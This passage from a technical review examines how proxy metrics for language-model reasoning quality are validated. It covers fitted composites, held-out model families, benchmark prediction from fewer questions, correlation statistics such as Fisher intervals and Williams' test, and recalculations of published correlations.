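| Ranking support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A more flexible support vector machine, which can also fit curved relationships, averaged 0.81 as well, so the flexibility gained nothing.

The single metric chosen most often was top-1 agreement with each token weighted by 1 minus its frequency, so that rare tokens count more. If "frequency" means a token's share of the whole text, even a token that makes up 5% of the text gets a weight of 0.95, and the metric is almost the same as TFA. Its performance would then be broadly in line with the 0.66 that Gulati and colleagues found for TFA on other models and problems.

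Patel and colleagues also report an *oracle*, which chooses the metrics using all six benchmarks and all 18 models. Its best single metric reached a correlation of 0.62, and its best set of three reached 0.88. They take 0.88 as a sign that the metrics contain the information needed to rank models. But a search through 82,160 sets on only 18 models would find a high correlation even if the metrics were fairly uninformative, so the 0.78 on held-out benchmarks is better evidence.

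The oracle's three weights are +1, +1 and −1, so the combination needed only the right three metrics and signs, not finely tuned weights. Equal weights don't mean equal influence, though, if the metrics differ in spread. The negative weight is on top-5 agreement over common tokens, even though higher agreement should be better. Patel and colleagues explain that it penalises models whose agreement with the expert is mostly on easy tokens. A simple average of the three metrics would have given this one a positive weight, but they didn't test that, so the comparison doesn't show how much better fitting is than averaging.

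### Which models were new?

Patel and colleagues left out each of the 15 possible pairs of the six benchmarks in turn. For each pair, they drew 20 random samples of 60% of the models, about 11 of the 18, and chose the metrics and weights using only those models' results on the other four benchmarks. They then ranked all 18 models on the two benchmarks left out.

The benchmarks were new, but 11 of the 18 models had been used to fit the weights. Of the 153 possible pairs of models, 55 consist of two fitted models and only 21 consist of two new ones. If a composite ranked the fitted models perfectly and the other seven no better than chance, its correlation over all 18 would still be about 11/18, or 0.61, on a benchmark that ordered the models much as the earlier benchmarks did. The support vector machine's 0.81 is well above that, so its weights seem to carry over to new models. But if it ranked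 the fitted models almost perfectly, a correlation of only about 0.5 on the new ones would produce the 0.81.

They also did not leave any whole family out of the fitting. The 18 models come from six base families, but nine are built on Qwen3, so any sample of 11 includes at least two Qwen3 models. The "new" models were therefore usually closely related to some of the fitted ones.

The appendix contains stricter splits, but none leaves out a whole model family. With three benchmarks left out and half the models used for fitting, the support vector machine still reached an average correlation of 0.74. With only one benchmark left for fitting, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models were available. Patel and colleagues explain that results from a single benchmark can't show whether a metric works generally or just happens to work on that benchmark.

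They also report that the spread of results between random samples shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01 as the share of models used for fitting rises from 20% to 90%. Part of this decrease is automatic, since two samples that each contain 90% of the same 18 models are nearly identical. The ±0.04 they give for the rank correlation of 0.81 has the same limitation. For 18 independent models, the standard 95% interval around that correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.93.

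Two further checks would help to interpret the result. The first is to recompute the metrics without the one expert of the three that is a Qwen model, because models built on Qwen3 may predict its text unusually well whatever their ability. The second is to rank the models by number of parameters, because six of the 18 are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a proxy could order those correctly just by reflecting their size.

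### Two tests with single metrics

Patel and colleagues also used their metrics to choose training data. They tested whether very small models could be used to predict which of 25 text collections would produce the best one-billion-parameter models, using models of both sizes that other researchers had trained on each collection. Top-5 agreement, weighted towards common tokens, ordered more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly with about 1/100,000 of the large model's training compute. However, Patel and colleagues seem to have singled out this metric after seeing how all 80 performed.

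This metric had a weight of −1 in the oracle's combination. The two results are compatible, because a metric can be useful alone and still need a negative weight when combined with metrics that overlap with it. A weight learned in one combination is therefore a poor guide to the metric's value elsewhere.

In the other test, they fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of one model, OLMo-3-7B, and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. To choose a metric, they fitted curves to the first half of the early checkpoints and kept the metric whose curve best predicted the second half. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when predicting from cross-entropy on web text and 5.5 from the amount of training. The metrics gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks. This test does extend beyond the fitted data, but only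 to later checkpoints of the same model.

### Why fitting did better here than in Putnam-AXIOM

Gulati and colleagues found no weights for the ROSCOE metrics that still worked when the models changed. Patel and colleagues had even fewer models per weight, with about 11 models and 80 metrics, but several differences between the studies probably helped them.

It may matter most that all the models predict the same expert solution. ROSCOE's metrics also pick up each model's writing style, and most of that variation disappears when the text is the same. Some remains because a model trained on text like the expert's will predict it more easily, and because models with different tokenisers divide the solution differently.

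The metrics also all describe the same probabilities, and for most of them it is clear whether a higher or lower value should be better. Many are nearly identical, which makes a good fit by chance less likely. ROSCOE's metrics are much more varied, and many had the wrong sign on Gulati and colleagues' models.

The third difference is the data used for fitting. Eleven models form 55 pairs on each benchmark, or up to 220 on four. These pairs are far from independent, because the same 11 models appear in all of them, but a weight has to work on four benchmarks at once to be useful. The penalty on large weights also matters, because the data can't determine all 80 weights. Eleven models differ in at most 10 independent directions per benchmark, or 40 on four, which leaves at least 40 directions undetermined. The penalty sets the weights to zero along those directions, where ordinary least squares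 could have given them any values.

The tests also differed. If Gulati and colleagues scored only new models, their test was much harder. Running the ranking support vector machine on the ROSCOE metrics with the same splits would show how much of the success is due to the metrics rather than to the method and the test.

### Leaving out a family

Nobody seems to have published a test of a composite of step-level metrics on held-out model families. The closest evidence comes from *benchmark prediction*, which estimates a model's score on a benchmark without running all of it. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes two main tasks: estimating a score from a model's answers to a few questions, and filling in missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks.

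Predicting a full benchmark score from some of its questions is nearly the same statistical problem as predicting accuracy from a composite of step-level metrics. It is easier, though, because a correct answer always adds to the full score and all questions use the same scale. The plain mean over randomly chosen questions is therefore right on average for any model, however unusual. A simple average of step-level metrics has no such guarantee.

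Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) ran the clearest test in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and left out one family in each of five runs (Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama or 01.AI). In each run, they fitted their method on 30 models from the other families and predicted the scores of the 19 to 59 models in the family left out.

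Their method first selects a tenth of the questions, one at a time, preferring questions that are informative about the total score and overlap little with those already selected. It then predicts the total by a form of ridge regression that also gives weights to pairs of questions. The table compares this with the plain mean of a random tenth of the questions. The last two rows come from a different test, on models stronger than those used for fitting, and use seven benchmarks instead of six.

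| Models tested | Rank correlation, fitted | Rank correlation, plain mean | Error, fitted | Error, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random models | 0.939 | 0.864 | 1.90 | 3.51 |
| A new family | 0.912 | 0.847 | 1.92 | 3.34 |
| Random models (seven benchmarks) | 0.951 | 0.886 | 1.93 | 3.54 |
| Stronger models (seven benchmarks) | 0.649 | 0.880 | 11.36 | 3.82 |

The fitted weights worked almost as well on a model family left out of the fitting. Their rank correlation fell by 0.03, and the plain mean's fell by 0.02 even though it has no weights that could overfit. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that models in the same family are harder to rank because they are more alike in ability. The rank correlation only compares models within the left-out family, but the error in the predicted scores also barely changed, so the method placed the family at about the right level overall.

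The family names look like the names of organisations on the leaderboard. If so, the fitting set could have included another organisation's adaptation of a Llama model while the test set contained Meta's own models, which would make the test easier.

Bowyer and colleagues also compared fitted weights with a plain mean on the same selected questions, this time with random models. The mean had a rank correlation of 0.943, ordinary ridge regression had 0.936, and the version with pairs of questions had 0.944. So for ranking, nearly all the improvement over random questions came from selecting good questions rather than from the weights. This is encouraging for a sparse combination with equal weights, provided that its signs and scales are right.

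Selection itself can go wrong on a new family. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, compared two ways of choosing test items for generated text such as summaries and translations. The first chooses one fixed subset, made up of the items whose scores best track the overall scores of the models used for calibration. The second is adaptive, so each model gets different items. It estimates the model's ability $\theta$ as the test goes on and assumes that the expected score on an item of difficulty $b$ is

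$$\mu = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

It then picks items whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability, since a very easy or very hard item reveals little.

Balkır and colleagues calibrated the fixed subset and the adaptive method on 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then tested them on one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon's Nova family. For each of nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, they used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting ranking with the one from the full dataset. The fixed subset reproduced the full-dataset ranking of the new models on five of the nine. On the two measures for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, its tau was −0.27 and −0.33, which Balkır and colleagues describe as roughly reverse order. The adaptive method scored 0.57 and 0.87 on those two measures and averaged 0.76 across all nine combinations,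 compared with 0.63 for the fixed subset and 0.58 for random items.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because three models form only three pairs. A tau of −0.33 means that two pairs were in the wrong order, and a random ranking would be perfect one time in six. The models were also hard to separate on TruthfulQA. On one measure, all the models scored within 0.7% of each other, and in the main experiment 73% of pairs were statistical ties even with every item used. On the other measure, 47% were ties.

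Still, the difference between the two methods makes sense, because estimates of an item's difficulty probably transfer better between model families than estimates of its usefulness. The fixed subset relies on estimates of usefulness, which may depend on the models used for calibration. The adaptive method discards items on which weaker models did better, then estimates only the difficulty of the rest and assumes they are all equally useful. This is like building a composite by fitting little more than the sign of each metric's weight.

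### Choosing benchmarks, and using the family as a clue

One can also select without looking at the target at all. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, chooses a few benchmarks that can stand in for the rest of a large collection. The method he recommends, *facility location*, looks for a set $A$ that maximises

$$F(A) = \sum_j \max_{i \in A}\, \max(0, r_{ij})$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$ over the models already tested. Each benchmark counts only through its best representative in the set. Of three near-identical chemistry tests, the method would therefore select one and gain almost nothing from adding a second.

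Smola tested this on 11 tables of public scores, using some models to estimate the correlations and others to check the predictions. Facility location was never significantly worse than the simple baselines or two selection rules based on information theory, and it ranked at or near the top on models released later. A more exact rule, which accounts for how the selected benchmarks work together, was significantly better in a few comparisons, but by at most 0.005 in $R^2$.

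Facility location could replace ROSCOE's ten alignment metrics with one or two representatives. Like Davis-Stober and colleagues' fixed weights, it doesn't use accuracies and so can't overfit to them, but it may favour metrics that have only trace length in common.

In *MODELLENS*, Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and use a model's family as an input. Their system recommends models for a dataset without running them on it, and learns from 1.62 million published results covering about 47,000 models. It scores each model by adding two parts. One depends only on the model's size and architecture family, and the other also uses the model's name and description, the dataset and the scoring method. Training sometimes hides a model's identity so that the system learns to judge unfamiliar models from the remaining information.

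Cai and colleagues held out 375 models by release date. That is a sensible test for a recommendation system, because new models are likely to resemble earlier ones in the same family, and using this resemblance helps users. But a proxy for reasoning quality would be seriously flawed if it scored a model well because related models did well. Such a proxy could pass a test on later models without measuring their reasoning at all, so splitting by date can't replace splitting by family.

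### Models stronger than the fitted ones

Benchmark prediction is much less accurate when the new models are better than the old ones. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. Each method used a new model's answers to only 50 questions. They first fitted the methods on a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest, then fitted them on the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

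| Method | Random models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Plain mean with a fitted correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Fitted weights reduced the error by more than a third on randomly chosen models but nearly tripled it on stronger ones. Increasing the number of questions to 200 reduced the plain mean's error on stronger models to 2.0 points, but ridge regression's error was still 11.1 points.

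Fitting can make predictions more accurate for models similar to those used in the fitting, but less accurate for a much stronger model. Suppose the fitted models' true scores on a benchmark average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each model is tested on 50 random questions, which gives a sampling error of about 7 points. The variance due to sampling (50) is then twice the variance due to real differences between models (25), so least squares fitting moves every observed score two thirds of the way back to 50%. For similar models, this reduces the typical error from 7.1 points to 4.1. A much stronger model with a true score of 80% will get about 80% on the sample, but its predicted score will be only about 60%.

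This kind of shrinkage changes the scores without changing the ranking. In Bowyer and colleagues' test, however, the ranking also got worse, with its correlation falling from 0.951 on random models to 0.649 on stronger ones, so the weights must have been wrong relative to each other. A likely reason is that a question that separates weak models from average ones is little help in ranking strong models, which may all get it right. Similarly, a step-level metric such as grammar might separate weak models from average ones but be useless once every model writes fluently.

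Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the fitted ones. For a pair of models, let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated. The similarity is

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models with 70% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions by chance. If they do so on 79%, their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except the plain mean, the error tended to be larger on models less similar to those used for fitting.

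The method in the last row of the table avoids most of the damage by keeping the plain mean as its starting point. For each new model, it uses the 50 answers to learn how that model's results relate to those of the older models, and then predicts the remaining questions. If the benchmark has $N$ questions and the sample has $n$, the estimate is

$$\text{sample mean} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\text{mean prediction outside the sample} - \text{mean prediction inside it}\right)$$

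Suppose a model gets 70% right on a sample of 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. If its predicted accuracy is 65% on those 50 and 60% on the other 950, the sample was probably a little too easy, and the estimate becomes $70 + 0.95 \times (60 - 65) = 65.25$. When the predictions are useless, the correction is small on average, and the estimate depends mostly on the plain mean of the sample.

A similar method could work for reasoning quality. Experts would grade a small random sample of a new model's traces, and a composite computed on all its traces would correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set. This would cost more than a purely automatic proxy, but the result would no longer depend on the composite being accurate for the new model.

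### How to test a fitted composite

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to fit a composite and use it on new models.

1. **Set aside the newest models.** Choose a release date before fitting anything, and keep all later models for a final test. They should include some that are stronger than every earlier model and some from new families.

2. **Group the remaining models into families.** This is harder than it sounds. In Patel and colleagues' study, the three Qwen2.5 models and the two Llama models learned from the outputs of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Counting shared training data, shared base models and shared developers would link those five to the nine Qwen3-based models. One group would then contain 14 of the 18 models, and leaving it out would leave four for fitting. Researchers could use a looser definition, but they would do better to collect models from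 more developers.

3. **Leave out one family at a time, and repeat every choice without it.** This includes the signs, the rescaling, the selection of metrics and the strength of any penalty. It is not enough to select the metrics on all the models and refit only the weights. On 18 independent models, the best of 80 unrelated noise metrics typically has a correlation of about 0.6 with accuracy, and it would keep that advantage in every later test on the same models. To choose the penalty, leave out families again within the fitting set. If the composite is also meant for new benchmarks, leave out a benchmark at the same time.

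4. **Compare the composite with simpler scores.** The most important are a simple average with signs fixed in advance and the best single metric, chosen without the family left out. Number of parameters is a useful third. If the models' answers are easy to check, include accuracy on 50 random questions, since a proxy that does worse than this may not be worth using.

5. **Count correctly ordered pairs.** Many families have only one or two members, which is too few for a correlation. Instead, pair each model in the family left out with every model outside it, and count how often the composite scores the more accurate one higher. Report this for each family separately, because one large family can dominate an average. With five families, the composite would have to beat the simple average in all five before luck became an unlikely explanation. If the two were equally good, that would happen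 about 3% of the time, while a win in at least four would happen 19% of the time.

6. **Fix the weights and run the final test once.** Refit on all the earlier models, publish the weights, and then score the models set aside in step 1. Report the results for stronger models and for new families separately. If researchers adjust the weights after seeing these results, the later models become part of the fitting data, and the next test needs models that nobody has used yet.

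## Checking a proxy against accuracy

In most tests so far, researchers judge a proxy by its correlation with final-answer accuracy. This correlation can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the proxy, because it also depends on the type of correlation, the models tested, and whether each data point is a model, a benchmark or a single answer.

### Pearson and rank correlation

*Pearson's correlation* measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If model $i$ has proxy score $x_i$ and accuracy $a_i$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar a$ are the averages over all models, then

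$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

Spearman's rank correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of scores, so only the order of the models matters. The two correlations can differ completely, as in this example with five invented models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.10 |
| B | 40 | 0.53 |
| C | 41 | 0.52 |
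| D | 42 | 0.51 |
| E | 43 | 0.50 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.99 and Spearman's is 0. Model A is so far below the others in both columns that a straight line fits well, even though the proxy reverses the order of the other four. Spearman's correlation reflects this reversal, but it penalises a swap between models one point apart as heavily as a swap between models thirty points apart. On a benchmark of 500 questions, an accuracy of about 40% has a standard error of about two points, so we can't tell the true order of those four models.

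As Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recount in *Tangled up in BLEU*, the organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, first compared automatic metrics with human ratings by Spearman's correlation. They switched to Pearson's in 2014 because many systems were nearly tied, but outliers can distort Pearson's correlation. In the 2019 results for English to German, a metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings over 22 systems, but −0.01 without two outlying systems. Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation. For Gujarati to English, leaving out one system raised the correlation of BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, from 0.83 to 0.97.

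Both correlations also depend on how much the models differ. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.66 with accuracy in a varied group of models, the correlation would be only 0.40 in a group with the same typical error but proxy scores half as spread out. A lower correlation on Putnam problems than on MATH would therefore not prove that TFA works less well on harder mathematics.

### How little 15 models can establish

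Gulati and colleagues give TFA's correlation with accuracy on MATH as 0.66 ± 0.02. Like their margin for Informativeness Chain, this one reflects only the spread over the seven subjects, not the uncertainty about how the metric would do on other models. The standard way to include that uncertainty is Fisher's method, which transforms the correlation so that its sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

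For $r = 0.66$ and 15 independent models, this gives $0.793 \pm 0.566$, which transforms back to an interval from 0.22 to 0.88 for the correlation. If family resemblance means the 15 models count as only eight independent ones, as in the earlier rough estimate, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.93. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.1 would take around 120 independent models.

Fisher's method assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared this method with the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the correlation each time. The bootstrap can resample the systems, the texts they summarise, or both. They split the systems and texts of three datasets in half, computed a 95% interval on one half, and checked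 whether it contained the correlation on the other. The table shows how often it did.

| Interval | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, texts only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap, systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap, both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues treat 95% as the ideal and recommend resampling both the systems and the texts. That ideal is arguably too strict, because the correlation on the second half has its own sampling error. A correct 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the second-half correlation only about 83% of the time, which is close to what Fisher's method achieved on two of the datasets. Resampling only the texts falls well short of both 95% and 83%. It treats the systems as fixed, as does the ± 0.02 for TFA.

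Testing on more texts doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports narrower intervals when metrics score the whole test set instead of only the texts that humans judged, but it also computes those intervals by resampling only the texts.

Intervals that include both sources of uncertainty can be too wide to be useful. Deutsch and colleagues found that Kendall's tau for ROUGE-2, a standard summarisation metric, could lie between −0.09 and 0.84 over 16 systems. The metric might therefore put between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

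### Comparing two metrics on the same models

Gulati and colleagues call TFA's lead over the best ROSCOE metric statistically significant, based on correlations of 0.66 ± 0.02 and 0.53 ± 0.05. Neither margin includes the variation from testing a different set of models, so the comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Checking whether the two Fisher intervals overlap would also be wrong, because both correlations use the same 15 accuracies. A model with an unusual accuracy might lower both correlations without changing their difference.

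The comparison needs a test for *dependent correlations*, which takes into account how closely the two metrics correlate with each other. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* describes the common malpractice of testing each correlation separately and comparing the outcomes. The test that translation researchers use is Williams' test. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the metrics' correlations with accuracy and $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other. Then

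$$t = (r_1 - r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,K + \frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{4}\,(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 - r_{12}^2 + 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}$$

Gulati and colleagues didn't publish $r_{12}$, the correlation between TFA and Informativeness Chain. If it is 0.5 (after reversing the sign of Informativeness Chain), $t$ is 0.64, but with 15 models, significance at the 5% level requires 2.18. The difference would be significant only if $r_{12}$ reached about 0.95, which is unlikely for metrics that work so differently.

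This doesn't mean that TFA is no better, since Williams' test rarely detects a difference under these conditions. Deutsch and colleagues compared a summarisation metric with a deliberately damaged version that used only a random share of each summary's words. The metric's correlation with human ratings was about 0.6, and the test almost never found a difference. Of 231 pairs of translation metrics with an average correlation of 0.9, 81 differed significantly, but only three did after they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6. Weak tests also leave many metrics tied. In one language pair at WMT 2017, nine metrics shared first place, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019).

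Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. It standardises both metrics, randomly swaps their scores on individual texts, and counts how often the swapped data give a larger difference than the real data. This detected the damaged metric far more often. It is risky with few models and thousands of problems, though, because the random swaps would give each model nearly the same average on both metrics, and almost any real difference would then look significant. Swapping the two metrics' scores for whole models avoids this, and 15 models allow only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ arrangements, few enough to try them all. *cocor*, a free package for the statistics language R, provides tests based on the correlations themselves.

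### Recalculating the Putnam correlation

Gulati and colleagues did not publish the individual models' scores on MATH, so outsiders can't check whether the 0.66 depends on one or two models. But they published TFA and accuracy for 14 open models on the Putnam problems. They report a correlation of 0.52 there, or 0.62 without two outliers, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. They suggest that reinforcement learning gave these two models a different writing style.

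The next table is a recalculation from the published scores. The ICML paper has 522 problems, while Gulati and colleagues' earlier version had 236.

| Models included | 522 problems | 236 problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Without Gemma-2B-Instruct | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Without the paper's two outliers | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The correlation of 0.49 falls by about half if Gemma-2B-Instruct is left out. This model solved only 5 of the 522 problems, and its TFA of 0.634 is far below the next lowest, 0.702. Leaving out any other single model gives a correlation between 0.44 and 0.57. The rank correlation falls less without Gemma-2B-Instruct, from 0.48 to 0.35.

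The model should still be kept, because it really is the weakest of the 14 and a proxy that ranks it last is correct. Mathur and colleagues' outlier rule would also keep it. The rule uses only the target score, here accuracy, because a model with an unusual combination of proxy and accuracy may reveal a real failure of the proxy. It removes a model if its accuracy differs from the median accuracy by more than 2.5 × 1.483 times the median of these absolute differences. Applied to the 522 problems, the rule removes Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct and, narrowly, NuminaMath-7B. The correlation across the remaining models is 0.55.

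But recognising one very weak model is easy. Over the other 13 models, the correlation of 0.24 has a Fisher interval from −0.36 to 0.70, so we can't tell from these data whether TFA ranks them any better than chance. Even for all 14 models, the interval includes zero, running from −0.06 to 0.81.

The published correlations don't quite match the published scores. All 14 TFA values are identical to three decimals in both versions of the paper, although the number of problems grew from 236 to 522. New averages would be unlikely to match that closely for every model, so the TFA values probably still come from the original 236 problems. The published correlation of 0.52 may also come from the older data, which gives 0.53 when recalculated. Neither version's accuracies reproduce the published correlation of 0.62.

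The last row of the table shows that correlations from small samples can be unreliable. The same TFA scores for the same 12 models have a correlation of 0.85 with one set of accuracies and 0.50 with the other. NuminaMath-7B's accuracy, for instance, was 4.7% on the original problems and 10.3% on the larger set.

### Across models and within one model

All of these correlations compare models. A proxy can also be used to pick the best of several answers from one model, but its correlation across models may be misleading for that purpose. Suppose the proxy is the number of steps in a trace, and three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions.

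| Model | Accuracy | Steps in right answers | Steps in wrong answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 6 | 10 | 8.4 |
| B | 60% | 12 | 16 | 13.6 |
| C | 80% | 18 | 22 | 18.8 |

Across models, the correlation between average steps and accuracy is 1.00. Within each model, the correlation between steps and correctness is negative, because wrong answers take four more steps than right ones. This could happen if stronger models write more overall, while each model writes most on questions that are hard for it. A proxy should therefore favor longer traces when ranking the models, but the shorter trace when choosing between two answers from model B. Pooling all 300 answers gives a correlation of −0.07, which hides both patterns.

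Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that it is more common than people think and most likely when researchers use data about one level, such as populations, to draw conclusions about another, such as individuals. *Repeated Measures Correlation* describes a method for measuring the association within individuals, regardless of differences between them. A similar method here would subtract each model's average proxy score and average correctness before correlating the two.

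*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual text-evaluation definitions of system-level and sample-level correlations. A *system-level* correlation is an across-model correlation. A *sample-level* correlation compares the models' outputs on one problem at a time and averages the results over problems, so it also compares models, even though it sounds like a within-model correlation.

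### Patterns that recur within ten models

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, estimated correlations separately within each of ten reasoning models, then looked for patterns that recurred. They measured three properties of a trace:

- its length in characters
- its *review ratio*, the share of the text that checks or restates earlier work (a language model labelled the passages)
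- its *failed-step fraction*, the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts (Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew each trace as a graph and marked these)

Each model answered 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions, 16 times each. The repetition matters because hard questions lead to both longer traces and more errors, so even within one model a plain correlation could simply reflect difficulty. For answer $k$ to question $q$, let $m_{qk}$ be the metric and $y_{qk}$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Feng and colleagues correlated

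$$m_{qk} - \bar m_q \quad\text{with}\quad y_{qk} - \bar y_q$$

where the bars are averages over the 16 answers to that question. They left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.

A lower failed-step fraction correlated with higher accuracy in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Shorter traces and lower review ratios did too in most models. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics, more reviewing correlated with higher accuracy, so a composite with one fixed weight for reviewing would be wrong for some models. Every correlation for the failed-step fraction was statistically significant, but this shows a consistent direction more than a strong effect, because with 4,800 answers even a correlation of 0.03 is significant.

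Feng and colleagues then tested the metric as a way to choose answers. For each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, they sampled 64 answers and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This improved on a random choice by roughly 5 to 13%, depending on the model. If those are percentage points, the gain is between two and four problems. The error bars come from resampling the answers, not the problems.

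In another experiment, they cut the last abandoned attempt out of traces that had ended in a wrong answer, and let the model continue from there. DeepSeek-R1 then reached the right answer 23.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% when the attempt stayed in. For GPT-oss-120B, the figures were 27.3% and 16.5%. Part of this gain might come from removing any late section of a trace already known to have gone wrong. Cutting equally long sections that weren't failed attempts would test this.

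The metrics were much less useful for comparing models. Feng and colleagues averaged each property over a model's traces and compared it with the model's accuracy, but found no consistent pattern. The failed-step fraction came closest, especially on the science questions. They attribute the inconsistency to differences in style, since some models check their work at length without becoming less accurate. So even a metric that predicts correctness within all ten models isn't necessarily a good proxy for ranking them.

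A pattern that predicts accuracy in several models can still fail in another. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tested whether a steady fall in the model's uncertainty during a trace predicts a correct answer. It did in three ordinary instruction-tuned models. In a fourth model, trained to imitate a reasoning model, only about 1% of traces had this pattern, too few for it to be a useful predictor.

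### TRACE and the difficulty of benchmarks

Kim and Yang validated their TRACE score with another kind of data point, one model's average on one benchmark. Across 273 points, from seven models on 39 benchmarks, accuracy has a correlation of 0.74 with TRACE, −0.15 with trace length and 0.22 with perplexity. They also calculated TRACE's correlation with accuracy separately for each model, and it ranged from 0.78 for Kimi-K2-Thinking to 0.91 for Qwen-Flash. They take this as evidence that the relationship holds within individual models.

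The relationship between TRACE and accuracy may hold mainly because some benchmarks are harder than others. TRACE gives hesitant writing a lower score, and a model is likely to hesitate more on hard questions, which it also gets wrong more often. A hard benchmark would then lower both TRACE and accuracy, even if TRACE couldn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

One way to check whether TRACE measures more than benchmark difficulty is to compare a model's TRACE scores with the accuracy of other models. In a recalculation from Kim and Yang's averages for seven groups of benchmarks, a model's scores correlate on average at 0.87 with its own accuracy and at 0.90 with the mean accuracy of the other six models. Averaging six models reduces noise, which raises the second figure a little. Since one model's reasoning can't affect another model's accuracy, benchmark difficulty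 could account for nearly all of the correlation within models.

Comparing the seven models on the same benchmarks removes most of the effect of difficulty. The table gives the correlation between TRACE and accuracy across models, recalculated for each group.

| Benchmarks | Correlation across seven models |
|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | −0.16 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | −0.05 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.29 |
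| AIME | 0.32 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.53 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 0.71 |
| GPQA | 0.92 |

With seven models, a correlation must exceed 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and only GPQA's does. The correlations for ARC and GSM8K are low partly because almost every model scores above 90% on both. Kimi-K2-Thinking is the exception on ARC, at 81%, and excluding it raises the correlation there from −0.16 to 0.51. Averaging each model's scores over all 39 benchmarks gives an across-model correlation of about 0.5, with a Fisher interval from about −0.4 to 0.9. TRACE may well be useful for ranking models, but the evidence for this comes from only seven models, even though there are 273 data points.

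Kim and Yang also chose their lists of good and bad transitions between sentences after trying various versions. If they tried those versions on these same benchmarks, the 0.74 is somewhat too high.

A training experiment gives better evidence that TRACE measures something useful within one model. A small model of 1.5 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and longer traces. Adding TRACE to the reward raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.7%, and on the harder part of ARC from 57.9% to 59.9%. The test questions were the same in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the gain.

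### What a validation report should state

These problems are easy to hide behind a single correlation, but a report can make them visible without much extra work.

- It should name every model and its family, and give each model's proxy score and accuracy. Where families are unclear, it can report how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts these cases as a share of all those in which at least one of the two models is wrong.
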